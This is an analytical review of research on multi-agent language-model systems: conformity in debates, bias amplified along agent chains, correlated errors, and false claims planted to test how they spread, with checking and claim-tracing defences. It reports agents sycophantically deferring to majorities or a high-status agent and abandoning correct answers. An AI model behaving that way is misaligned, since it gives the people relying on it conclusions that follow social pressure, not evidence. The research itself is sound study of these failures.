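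To control the bias directly, Okawa moved to tasks with no right answer. Agents chose between two neutral symbols, such as O and I, or decided whether Jane or John should get the first of two work tasks. Okawa strengthened or weakened the bias by adding a number to the model's internal score for one option, then mapped the final consensus for many combinations of bias and temperature. For GPT-4.1 Nano, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3, even a weak bias led to near-complete agreement at low temperatures, while higher temperatures suppressed this agreement.

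These maps look like the ones the theory produces, but they are weaker evidence for conformity than they seem. A low temperature exaggerates each agent's bias even without interaction, so independent agents would also agree strongly in the low-temperature region. Changes between rounds are better evidence, because independent agents would have no reason to move closer together. In the Jane and John task, groups of Llama 405B agents converged within a few rounds, roughly as the equation predicts.

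Okawa also estimated each model's conformity and bias from how its groups shifted between rounds. With these estimates, the equation matched the final consensus of 11-agent groups well at a temperature of 1.2, partly because the estimates came from debates of the same kind. In a harder test, the equation also came close when it forecast the results of mixed-model groups using estimates from single-model groups only.

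The estimates create a problem for the theory, however. DeepSeek had the strongest positive conformity and the Llama models were also positive, but the GPT models had a negative *J*, which means that their agents move away from the majority. In the equation, a weak bias then can't build up from round to round. At low temperatures, the group either flips between the options every round or, if its bias is strong enough, agrees because each agent already favours the same option. Yet groups of GPT-4.1 Nano agents lock in, both in the maps and in the portfolio task.

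Okawa interprets the negative values as weaker conformity, but this does not resolve the conflict. The lock-in in the maps may come mostly from individual bias at low temperature, although this explanation does not fit the portfolio task well, where the bias grew after the agents saw one another's proposals. A model's conformity may also change with the temperature or the task, in which case a single estimate would not describe it.

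### Changing how agents influence one another

In Okawa's full version of the equation, *J* is the pull of each visible agent multiplied by the number of other agents that one agent sees. Suppose each visible agent has a pull of 0.1. In a group of 11 where everyone sees everyone, *J* is 1, and at a temperature of 0.8 the ratio *J*/*T* is 1.25. If each agent sees only five others, the ratio drops to about 0.63 and the group falls below the threshold. Seeing fewer agents lowers the ratio only if agents respond to how many others hold a view. If they respond to the percentage, the average pull stays the same but becomes more random.

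In Okawa's experiments, consensus was weaker when agents had fewer links to each other and when top-p was higher. A higher top-p adds randomness by letting the model draw from a wider range of its less likely answers.

The results for two other changes are unclear because the paper's text and figure caption contradict each other. One change showed agents how confident the others were, which increases conformity according to the text but reduces it according to the caption. The other used seven system prompts, ranging from one that put honesty first to one that told the agent to please the other participants and agree with them. Sycophantic prompts should increase conformity and strengthen consensus, as the caption reports. But the text says that all four changes weakened consensus and calls this consistent with the theory. The paper therefore reasonably supports sparser links as a remedy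 but gives much less guidance on confidence and sycophancy.

### What a higher temperature costs

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to stop a weak bias from taking over, but it also makes the group worse at questions it would have answered well. When a question has a right answer, *h* includes the agent's tendency to choose that answer as well as its bias, and the equation divides both by *T*. For example, an agent with a pull of *h* = 1 towards the right answer is right 88% of the time alone at *T* = 1 and 73% at *T* = 2. In a large group with *J* = 1, accuracy settles at 98% at *T* = 1 and 84% at *T* = 2.

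Okawa did not measure this trade-off separately. In the two realistic tasks, groups performed worse at low temperatures, so at higher temperatures the reduction in bias apparently outweighed any loss of skill. That may not hold for a long calculation or a piece of code, where one unlikely word can spoil the result. A higher temperature also doesn't protect a large group from bias when the group ends with a vote. In the example above, agents at *T* = 2 still choose A 52.5% of the time, so among 1,001 agents A wins a majority about nine times in ten.

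### Majorities that outweigh evidence

Okawa's neutral tasks contain no evidence, so nothing counteracts conformity. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set a majority against a better-informed minority. In their first experiment, a false news story circulated widely and came from outlets with authoritative names, while the correction appeared only in specialist sources. Seven agents gathered popular reports quickly, and three checked the specialist sources. After each of five rounds, a summary agent decided whether the story was true. Its final verdict was wrong in 6 of 10 runs.

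The researchers did not run the same story without a majority in its favour, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the majority from that of the authoritative outlets and high view counts. A second experiment comes closer to isolating the majority's effect. In it, agents debated how to fix a new phone that was overheating and losing battery power. Analyst agents, working from customer reviews, wanted to slow the processor. Engineer agents had found a software fault and wanted to patch it, which was the right answer. A moderator heard both sides for five rounds and then decided. The researchers varied which side had seven agents and which had three, and which side the moderator's instructions initially favoured.

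| Majority | Moderator's initial preference | Runs in which the moderator switched |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts (wrong) | Engineers | 4 of 4 |
| Engineers (right) | Analysts | 3 of 4 |
| Engineers (right) | Engineers | 0 of 4 |

The moderator always abandoned a correct position when the majority was wrong, and usually corrected a mistaken one when the majority was right. In the fourth condition, where the moderator started on the side of the wrong majority, about two thirds of its judgments stayed with that side. Conformity therefore did harm or good depending on whether the majority was right. Four runs per condition are too few to establish how strong the effect is.

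### One agent with authority

Okawa's equation gives every visible agent the same influence. Huang and colleagues examined what happens when one agent's opinion carries more weight. Five agents worked on a medical case one after another instead of debating it. The first added risk scores, and the second recommended the treatment that clinical guidelines supported. The third played a senior doctor with strong biases and recommended a worse treatment. The fourth checked for allergies, dosing errors and similar hazards, and the fifth wrote the final plan.

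The final plan followed the guidelines in all 10 runs with no mention of the senior doctor's status. In another 10 runs, the prompts for the last two agents described the doctor as highly experienced, and the final plan was wrong every time, even though the prompts included a statement that authorities can be mistaken.

The researchers had told the fourth agent to stick to procedural checks and avoid new clinical reasoning, which limited its ability to object to a plan that was worse but not obviously dangerous. Only the fifth agent was really free to weigh the two treatments, so the rise from 0 to 10 errors does not show that any respected agent can control a group.

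The abstract of the conference version, *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, concludes that existing agent-level safeguards cannot prevent such risks. The medical experiment supports a narrower conclusion. A warning in the prompt failed, but another agent-level prompt change, leaving out the description of the doctor's status, eliminated the errors.

### Agents that never change their opinion

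A few agents can also gain influence by refusing to revise their answers. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) had 50 Llama 3.2 agents hold a discussion in which each agent saw all the others' opinions and reasons. Opinions ranged from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Between 0 and 10 agents stayed at +2 throughout, while the rest started at −1, 0 or 1 and could move by at most one step in each of ten rounds. The team ran each setting 15 times at a temperature of 0.7.

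They compared the results with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a standard mathematical account of how people influence one another's opinions. In that model an agent never entirely lets go of its first opinion. With equal influence among the others, its opinion *o* in the next round is

*o*(*k*+1) = *s* × *o*(0) + (1 − *s*) × (average opinion of the others in round *k*),

where *s* is the weight on its first opinion. Berjawi and colleagues set *s* to 0.5 for the agents that could change. The table shows how far these agents moved on average:

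| Biased agents | Friedkin-Johnsen model | AI safety regulation | Vaccine mandates | Stricter immigration policy | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 |

When ten agents, a fifth of the group, were biased, the language-model agents moved three to four times as far as the mathematical model predicted. But on three of the four topics, they drifted considerably towards agreement even without any biased agents. This drift presumably reflects a bias that all the agents share, so only the increase above the first row can be due to the stubborn minority. AI safety regulation shows the minority's effect most clearly, because the agents barely moved on that topic without it.

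Berjawi and colleagues conclude that discussion in language amplifies the influence of a minority, but their choice of *s* alone could explain the difference. The prompt included each language-model agent's previous opinion but not its first one, so nothing held the agent to its starting point. If *s* is 0, the agents simply average the opinions around them, and the equation gives a shift of about 1.8 after ten rounds with ten biased agents, 1.5 with six and 0.7 with two. On AI safety regulation, the language-model agents moved less than this in all three cases. The experiment shows that a stubborn minority can move these agents a long way, but not that they are easier to move than agents that simply average.

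The agents' written reasons also became more like those of the biased minority, and this similarity was high even in some settings where opinions had shifted only moderately. Someone who monitored only the text could therefore overestimate how much the group agreed. The researchers measured similarity only in the final round, so they could not tell whether the wording or the opinions changed first.

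### Debate or a plain vote

Conformity would be worth accepting if debate made groups much more accurate. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked how much of debate's benefit comes from the discussion and how much from having several answers to vote on. They gave groups of five agents seven sets of questions on subjects including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. They compared three forms of debate, each run for two, three and five rounds, with a majority vote on the agents' first answers.

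| Method | Average accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | Average accuracy, Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best of the nine debate settings | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Worst of the nine debate settings | 65.5% | 56.7% |

On average, the vote beat every form of debate for both models. Choi and colleagues write that debate consistently outperformed a single agent, but their averages show this in only 9 of the 18 cases. The worst results came from debates in which a central agent combined the answers. Debate was particularly harmful in arithmetic, where a vote among Qwen agents was right 99% of the time, compared with 67% after five rounds of open debate.

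Debate did better than voting on some subjects. In professional medicine, all nine debate settings with Qwen beat the vote by one to two percentage points. When the researchers gave the agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the best debate scored 84.2% on the same subject, compared with 82.4% for the vote. Debate may therefore be useful where the agents' reasons contain information that would be lost by only counting their answers. Most of the tests used small models, but the vote also did about as well as the best debate when the researchers tested the larger Qwen2.5-32B on two of the question sets.

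Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer. Each time the agent sees another agent give an answer, it adds one to that answer's weight. Suppose an agent has weight 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so it is right with probability 0.6. If five agents with the same belief answer, on average three will be right and two wrong. The weights then become 6 and 4, and the probability is still 0.6. Individual debates may drift towards the right answer or away from it, but the average stays the same from round to round, which makes the process a martingale. The researchers also found that individual agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat across rounds.

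This seems to contradict Okawa's finding that a slight lead grows. The two models differ in how strongly an agent reacts to what it sees. In Choi and colleagues' model, an agent that sees 60% of the group choose an answer chooses it 60% of the time, so on average a lead neither grows nor shrinks. This corresponds to *J*/*T* = 1 with no further pull from individual bias, which is exactly Okawa's threshold. A stronger reaction would increase the lead, and a weaker one would reduce it. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different AI models, so both could be right about the groups they tested.

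Choi and colleagues also found that more conformity can help. In one variant, an agent kept its answer whenever it matched the previous round's majority. In another, it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both raised the average accuracy of two-round open debates with Qwen from 73.3% to about 76%, slightly below the plain vote. The rules worked because the majority was usually right on these questions. They would hold a group just as firmly to a biased majority, and an agent in a debate usually can't tell whether the majority is biased.

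## How bias and error grow as work passes from agent to agent

Agents in a chain usually answer only once, unlike those in a debate, so a slight preference or a small mistake near the start can shape everything after it.

### What the next agent receives

The second agent in a chain receives the original question along with the first agent's answer, its reasons, or both. Later agents may receive the work of every earlier agent or only that of the agent just before them. A language model receives all of this as text in one prompt, and often nothing in the prompt shows which claims an earlier agent established and which it guessed.

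Li, Gao and Wang (2026) give an example of this effect in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*. Three writers, aged 50, 80 and 100, had each posted something close to hate speech on a website, and four DeepSeek-R1 agents in a row had to decide whose case to "prioritise". The first agent gave the 100-year-old a probability of 0.5, arguing that her age and Hispanic background made her case the most sensitive. The second raised this to 0.6, and the third and fourth to 0.7. The later agents had no new information, and their reasons repeated the first agent's argument, in places almost word for word.

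Treating earlier answers as evidence is sensible if the agents reached them independently. Suppose each agent, working alone, picks the better of two options 60% of the time. If three agents independently pick the same option, the odds that it is the better one are (0.6/0.4)³, or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%. But if the second and third agents copied the first, the probability is still 60%. A fourth agent that mistakes these copies for independent answers will therefore be too confident. Li and colleagues attribute the growth of bias they measured in their chains to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what they are told, although their experiments do not isolate the cause.

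### Seventy forced choices

The experiment started from Discrim-Eval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people that Anthropic published to test for discrimination. Current models answer most of these questions the same way whoever the person is, which leaves little bias to study. Li and colleagues therefore rewrote 70 scenarios as choices among three people who differ in age, gender and race. The scenarios include a kidney transplant, a work visa and a job offer. Each agent had to divide a probability of 1 among the three people and give a reason. In the basic set-up, four agents with the same model and instructions answered one after another, and each saw the reasoning of the agents before it.

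The researchers define bias as distance from an even split and measure it with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For *k* options, with the probabilities sorted so that *p*₁ is the smallest, their formula is

*G* = Σₗ (2*l* − *k* − 1) *p*ₗ / (*k* − 1).

With three options, the weights on the sorted probabilities are −2, 0 and 2, so *G* is the largest probability minus the smallest. It is 0.4 for {0.6, 0.2, 0.2} and 0.6 for {0.7, 0.2, 0.1}. The worked example in the same paper gives 0.267 and 0.400 for these answers because it divides by *k* instead of *k* − 1. With either divisor, the second answer scores 1.5 times as high as the first. The published averages appear to follow the worked example. If so, multiplying them by 1.5 gives the average gap in probability between the most and least favoured person.

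The amplification factor is the average Gini coefficient of a later agent divided by that of the first. A factor above 1 means that answers have become more uneven along the chain.

| Model | First agent | Fourth agent | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.099 | 0.163 | 1.65 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.140 | 0.212 | 1.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.270 | 0.384 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.077 | 0.109 | 1.41 |
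| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.133 | 0.186 | 1.39 |
| GLM-4v-flash | 0.151 | 0.194 | 1.29 |
| Step-1-flash | 0.070 | 0.085 | 1.22 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 0.149 | 0.119 | 0.80 |

Answers became more uneven with seven of the eight models. The Gemini chain ended with more even answers than it began with, although Li and colleagues call the amplification consistent. The changes are moderate in absolute terms. With DeepSeek-V3, the average gap between the most and least favoured person grew from about 20 to 28 percentage points.

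When each agent saw only its immediate predecessor's opinion, DeepSeek chains still amplified bias, though less than when agents saw the full history. This fits the idea that an argument gains weight each time it reappears.

### Roles, networks and longer chains

Answers still became more uneven from the first agent to the last when agents had different roles, although developers often hope that such agents will correct one another. Li and colleagues tried a chain of professions (doctor, engineer, lawyer and merchant), a chain of functions (judge, analyst, reflector and summariser) and a mixture of the two. The only exception was Gemini in the chain of professions. The most useful role was the reflector, whose job was to evaluate the earlier analyses. Its answers were more even than the analyst's with six of the eight models, and more even than the first agent's with three. The summariser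 then made the answers more uneven again with all eight models.

Role instructions also change an agent's answers directly, which makes it harder to compare the first and last agents. In one network of DeepSeek-R1 agents, for example, the lawyer scored 0.16 after reading the reasoning of a judge that scored 0.28. Some of the rise in these chains may therefore come from the way a summariser writes, regardless of what it has read. The chain of identical agents gives clearer evidence because it avoids this problem.

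The team then moved from chains to three networks. In the parallel design, a judge's answer goes to four agents with professions and a summariser combines the results. The fully connected design adds more links among the same six roles. The spindle design has seven agents and summarises twice, once in the middle and once at the end. The amplification factor ranged from 1.02 to 2.33 across all models and networks. According to the text, the fully connected network often amplified most, but on the published averages the spindle had the highest final factor with six of the eight models, so summarising twice may matter more than the number of links.

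Joining four fully connected units end to end raised the factor to between 1.65 and 2.56 in the four models tested. More than half of the increase came in the first unit, so bias grew quickly and then began to level off. Okawa's equation produces a similar curve when conformity is too weak to carry a group to near-unanimity. (A network that mixed GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek-R1 amplified too, by an amount between those of the two models alone.)

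### More decisive or more biased?

The Gini coefficient rises whenever answers become more decisive, whether or not the change is justified. Four Qwen-Max agents favoured giving a kidney to a 50-year-old over patients aged 80 and 90, because a younger patient would probably benefit for longer. The probability they assigned to this choice rose from 0.8 at the start to 0.9 at the end. Under this measure, that counts as strong and growing bias, although many doctors would consider expected benefit relevant to a transplant. The researchers also report variance and entropy, which have the same weakness because they too measure only how uneven an answer is.

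The measure also doesn't show whether the same groups are favoured each time. Suppose that in three scenarios a chain leans first towards a woman, then towards a man and then towards a non-binary person, and that each time the shares change from {0.6, 0.2, 0.2} to {0.7, 0.2, 0.1}. The Gini coefficient rises by half in each scenario, yet each group's average share across the three can remain one third.

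Showing that particular groups are favoured requires counting who is chosen. Li and colleagues did this for the last agent in a DeepSeek-V3 chain, whose top choices across the 70 scenarios leaned towards younger people, women and Black people. This is evidence of a preference in one model's final answers, but showing that the chain strengthened it would require the same count for the first agent. The count also does not cleanly separate the effects of age, gender and race, because the people in each scenario differ in all three at once. Rerunning each scenario with the identities swapped would be a better test.

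The prompts also told the agents to consider "age, race, gender" and to choose someone, so the experiment does not show that agents would use these traits unprompted. The abstract describes amplification even when isolated agents are neutral, but the first agents all scored above zero and looked nearly neutral only on the original yes-or-no questions. The naming game therefore remains the better evidence that neutral agents can form a biased group.

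Li and colleagues also added a sentence to one visa scenario: "Innovative achievements are often accomplished by young people in society." Without it, a Gemini agent gave applicants aged 40, 60 and 90 probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. With it, the first agent in a chain answered 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other three answered 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The researchers call the sentence neutral, but it plainly favours the young, and the agents had instructions to consider it. Four fifths of the increase in the gap between the youngest and oldest applicants appeared in the first agent's answer, before anything passed along the chain. The example is a good reason to check the documents that reach the first agent. It is weak evidence that bias grows between agents, because it covers a single scenario and the later agents added little to the gap.

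### How errors accumulate

Errors can build up in a chain even if no agent is influenced by another. Suppose ten agents each perform one step of a job, and each step has an independent 5% chance of going wrong. The chance that all ten steps go right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the job fails about 40% of the time if any error spoils it.

Checking can change this in two ways. A checker after every step might catch and correct 80% of new errors, which cuts the chance of an uncorrected error from 5% to 1% per step. Alternatively, the agents themselves might notice what they have inherited. If each agent repairs an existing error with probability 0.2, and introduces one into correct work with probability 0.05, the share of faulty jobs *e* changes from one step to the next according to

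*e*(*n*+1) = 0.8 *e*(*n*) + 0.05 (1 − *e*(*n*)).

| Steps | No checking | A checker catches 80% of new errors | Each agent repairs 20% of inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 15% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 20% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 20% |

The checker does better in short chains, but any error it misses stays in the work. With repair, the failure rate never rises above 20%, however long the chain, because agents have another chance to find old errors at every step. Both columns assume that agents can recognise errors. A checker that runs the same model as the workers might catch only 30% of new errors, and a ten-step job would still fail 30% of the time. Real steps are also rarely independent, since one wrong figure can make every later calculation wrong.

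### Errors in the working and in the result

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of checking arrangements. It covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one arrangement of agents and one set of tasks. The study used nine models, the newest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and six sets of tasks that required many steps and the use of tools. All arrangements had the same tools and prompts, and a matched budget for reasoning.

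One arrangement used a single agent. In the independent arrangement, several agents worked in parallel and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the others, the agents debated as peers, reported to a central orchestrator that checked their work, or, in the hybrid arrangement, did both.

Kim and colleagues measured error amplification at two levels. Trace-level amplification is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the trace, the log of everything the agents write while they work. Task-level amplification is the share of tasks a team fails divided by the share a single agent fails. The last column below shows task-level amplification, calculated from the published average success rates.

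| Arrangement | Trace-level amplification | Tasks completed | Task-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Peer debate | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Central orchestrator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

Independent agents failed only about 1.2 times as many tasks as a single agent, far below the factor of 17.2. Kim and colleagues' own estimate of task-level amplification is roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Part of the gap arises because a single agent already fails 53.4% of the tasks, so a team that failed every one would reach a factor of only 1.87. The larger factor also counts errors in the log rather than failed tasks. Such an error may create a lot of extra text and then be corrected, or it may occur in a task that would have failed anyway.

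The trace-level figure did not significantly predict success in a statistical model that included the other features of each arrangement (*p* = 0.658). That test was weak, however, because it used a single trace-level value per arrangement for all the tasks. The 17.2 also does not measure how errors grow along a chain of agents, because the independent agents never exchanged messages and their mistakes went straight into the joined output.

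Central checking caught some kinds of error. Agents omitted relevant earlier information in 24.1% of cases when they worked independently and in 8.3% under an orchestrator. Numerical errors fell less, from 23.2% to 18.3%. The three arrangements with some form of checking made, on average, 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent. In the hybrid, though, numerical errors rose to 26.4%, and misread messages and other coordination failures caused further errors.

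These corrections barely affected the average number of completed tasks, probably because, with a fixed budget, checking and coordination leave less for the task itself. A centrally coordinated team took 27.7 turns of reasoning per task, while a single agent took 7.2.

Whether a team's benefits outweigh this drawback depends on the task. On financial analysis, a centrally coordinated team scored 63.1% and a single agent 34.9%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. Teams did worst on crafting tasks from the game Minecraft, where independent agents scored 17.0% and a single agent 56.8%, a relative loss of 70.0%. Even teams with an orchestrator scored only half as much as a single agent. A single agent just had to look up a recipe, place the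 materials and craft the item, but teams divided these few steps among several agents and used their budget on messages.

Across all team arrangements and sets of tasks, the average change was −0.3%. On software repairs, where most models already succeeded alone more than 45% of the time, every kind of team did slightly or moderately worse than one agent. A central checker therefore makes the most sense when the parts of a job can be done separately and a single agent often fails.

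### When an error spreads

An error can also spread through a network the way an infection does. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, follow one false claim and let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* repeats it or relies on it in round *t*. An agent that has adopted the claim drops it in each round with probability δ. Each colleague whose output it reads, and who has adopted the claim, passes it on with probability β. This gives

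*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β *s*ⱼ(*t*))].

The product runs over the colleagues that agent *i* reads, and it is the probability that none of them passes the claim on. While few agents have adopted the claim, the equation simplifies and yields a condition for spread:

β × ρ > δ.

Here ρ is the spectral radius of the network, which measures how strongly its links amplify whatever passes through them. If every agent reads *k* others, ρ equals *k*, so five agents who all read one another give ρ = 4. With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.25, β × ρ is 0.4, which exceeds δ, and the claim's reach grows by about 15% per round at first. If each agent reads only two others, β × ρ falls to 0.2 and the claim gradually dies out. Better correction can also stop the spread.

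The condition doesn't work for a one-way chain, where an error at the start can easily travel to the end. Messages don't circulate in such a chain, so ρ is zero and the condition wrongly predicts that no error will spread. In the researchers' calibration runs with a chain of five agents, a tracked piece of text ended up in the output of 92% of the agents. The condition is useful for groups that exchange messages repeatedly, but the arithmetic of accumulating errors is a better guide to chains.

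The full equation matched the calibration runs closely, but this is modest support because the researchers adjusted β and δ to fit each network and compared the result with only four points in time. The tracked text was a meaningless code word, so the runs show how readily agents repeat something but little about what they would believe. Xie and colleagues describe their risk indicator as a heuristic that cannot guarantee safety in use.

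They then planted one outdated claim at the start and measured how far it spread in six common frameworks for building multi-agent systems. In five of them, every agent ended up repeating the claim or relying on it. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents did. Some of the groups included a reviewer, but this did not stop the spread. In chains, the claim advanced one agent at a time, whereas in groups with a coordinator it jumped to the workers once the coordinator had adopted it.

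These figures probably overstate the danger from everyday mistakes. The groups had only three or four agents, and the false claim was presented with more authority than an accidental error would have. In separate runs, a false claim stated plainly in an ordinary message seldom reached the final result. The main exception was the framework MetaGPT on multi-step calculations, where the claim reached the final result in 47% of runs.

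A coordinator can stop errors or spread them. In the two frameworks built around a coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, while the measured spread from a worker was only 10% in one framework and 16% in the other. A system that relies on central checking therefore also needs a check on the coordinator's own work.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse as work builds on them. This is plausible, but their evidence is the number of faulty rounds before a correction, which naturally rises the later the correction comes. They did not measure whether late corrections fail more often.

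### Tracing claims back to their source

The remedy that Xie and colleagues propose leaves the network as it is and inspects the messages. A program between the agents works as follows:

1. It splits each message into single claims.
2. It compares each claim with a record of claims that it has already confirmed.
3. Claims that follow from the record pass through. Claims that contradict it go back to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite.
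4. Claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts go through with a warning label or undergo a fuller check against outside evidence. The lightest setting only labels them, the middle one checks those from influential agents, and the strictest checks them all.

The team tested this on three frameworks by inserting false claims, including some designed to be hard to reject. The final result was free of the false claim in 89% of runs with the lightest setting, 93% with the middle one and 94% with the strictest, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages before sending them. Self-review did much better against plainly stated false claims, at 73% to 100% depending on the framework, so its disadvantage is likely to be smaller for ordinary errors.

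The extra safety takes more tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). A usable and clean result took about 13,000 tokens with self-review, 21,000 with the lightest setting and 58,000 with the strictest. Almost all the benefit over self-review came with the lightest setting, so the strictest is hard to justify unless an error would be very harmful.

Detecting errors achieved almost nothing on its own. When the researchers kept the checks but stopped the program from blocking claims or sending them back, only 3.1% of final results were clean, about the same as the 2.2% with no protection. The record of confirmed claims is also a weak point, because the small model that does the comparison accepted 2.3% of unsupported claims as supported in a separate test. Once such a claim is in the record, the program will treat it as established and may send back a later correction as an error.

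## Whether mixing different models reduces shared bias

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so developers might expect a group whose agents run different models or settings to correct itself better. How much mixing helps depends on how much the models' mistakes and biases differ, and on how the group combines its answers.

### What shared mistakes do to a vote

Suppose each agent answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 20% of the time and the majority decides. The table shows how often the majority is wrong. In the middle column, all the agents are wrong together on 10% of questions and make the rest of their mistakes independently.

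| Agents | All mistakes independent | Half of each agent's mistakes shared | All mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.0% | 20% |

Adding agents cannot bring the middle column below 10%, because voting can't correct a mistake that every agent makes. Copies of one model usually fall between the outer columns, since random sampling makes some of their mistakes differ. This is why a plain vote among copies could still beat a single agent in the tests by Choi and colleagues. Mixing models is meant to reduce the shared mistakes that voting among copies can't remove.

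### How similar are the models?

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that hire from the same pool of applicants, ranking them with either a shared algorithm or their own evaluators. If both firms use the algorithm, the one that chooses second always gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas with separate evaluators it often gets its own first choice because the other firm wanted someone else. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the firms' combined hires can be worse under the algorithm even if it is more accurate than either firm's evaluators, and that each firm may still have a reason to use it. The firms never discuss the applicants, so the loss comes from giving up a second opinion rather than from conformity.

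Models from different companies can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared over 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models that shared a provider or an architecture made more similar errors, but large and accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. Mixing may therefore help least with the models a developer would most want to use.

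Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A tempting wrong option can lead unrelated models to the same error, which harms a vote as much as an error from shared training would. A faulty answer key also marks all good models wrong in the same way, but this doesn't make their vote less accurate.

Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, compared models' general tendencies rather than their mistakes. He gave up to 18 models from six developers short passages with a blank to fill, and scored their choices from 1 to 5 on each of 18 dimensions. Models from different developers differed most clearly on types of sycophancy. On moral sycophancy, where a higher score means more deference, Meta's models averaged 2.03 and Anthropic's 1.48. On overconfidence, the developers' averages lay between 1.85 and 1.98, too close to be a meaningful difference.

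Mixing models from different developers might therefore dilute a group's sycophancy but would probably not lower its average overconfidence. The group could still benefit if its members were overconfident about different things, which average scores don't show. A model's developer is also a poor guide to how it behaves. On false balance, the habit of treating two sides as equal when the evidence favours one, one small Llama model scored 2.23 and a larger one 1.34, which was lower than any of the three Anthropic models. The questionnaire has not been formally validated, and each model took it only once. Bosnjakovic expressly declines to recommend mixing providers as a safety measure.

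### Mixed models in a debate

Okawa tested mixing directly, in debates among three agents at a temperature of 1.2. Each agent ran GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek. The agents chose between two options while Okawa varied the strength of their bias. The share whose final choice was the first option varied between 15% and 75% in single-model groups, but only between 25% and 60% in mixed groups.

Some of this narrowing would happen even if the models didn't interact, because the average of several models can't be more extreme than the most extreme of them. The ranges also don't show whether a mixed group was less biased than a group made up only of its least biased model would have been.

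The spin model suggests a further reason. In a mixed group, each agent *i* has its own conformity *J*ᵢ and bias *h*ᵢ, and the group's next average choice is the average of the members' responses:

*m*(*t*+1) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ tanh[(*J*ᵢ *m*(*t*) + *h*ᵢ)/*T*].

A small lead grows if the group responds steeply to it. Agents with different values of *J* and *h* respond most steeply at different points, or to different degrees, so their average response is flatter than that of the most responsive members. The equation gives these results for a large group that starts near an even split at *T* = 0.5:

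| Agents in the group | Final share choosing A |
|---|---|
| All conform (*J* = 1) and lean slightly to A (*h* = 0.05) | 98% |
| All lean slightly to A; half conform and half move slightly away from the majority (*J* = −0.2) | 64% |
| All conform; half lean slightly to A and half slightly to B (*h* = ±0.05) | 98% or 2%, by chance |
| All conform; half lean strongly to A and half strongly to B (*h* = ±0.5) | 50% |

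In the second group, agents that resist the majority keep the lead from growing unchecked. The group still favours A more than a single agent's 55%, because all its members lean towards A. This case may be the closest to the experiment, since Okawa estimated negative conformity for the GPT models.

The third group has no overall bias, but its members still influence one another until nearly all of them agree. Over many decisions, A and B would win equally often, yet each decision would look like a firm consensus. The differences are large enough to remove the threshold only in the fourth group, where a small lead shrinks by about 16% per round. This group never agrees, so the decision has to be made another way.

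### Mixed temperatures

Okawa also mixed sampling temperatures within a single model, using the portfolio and judging tasks. Every agent in the comparison groups ran at 1.5. The mixed groups used temperatures of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 for investors, and five temperatures from 1.3 to 1.7 for judges.

| Task | Bias, one temperature | Bias, mixed temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolios | 0.918 ± 0.010 | 0.898 ± 0.010 |
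| Judging | 0.895 ± 0.038 | 0.876 ± 0.003 |

Bias fell by about 0.02 in both tasks, and performance rose slightly. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty, particularly for the judges. The mixed groups had six investors and ten judges, whereas Okawa's original groups had ten investors and six judges. If the comparison groups kept their original sizes, as the paper implies, the change in size could also have affected the results.

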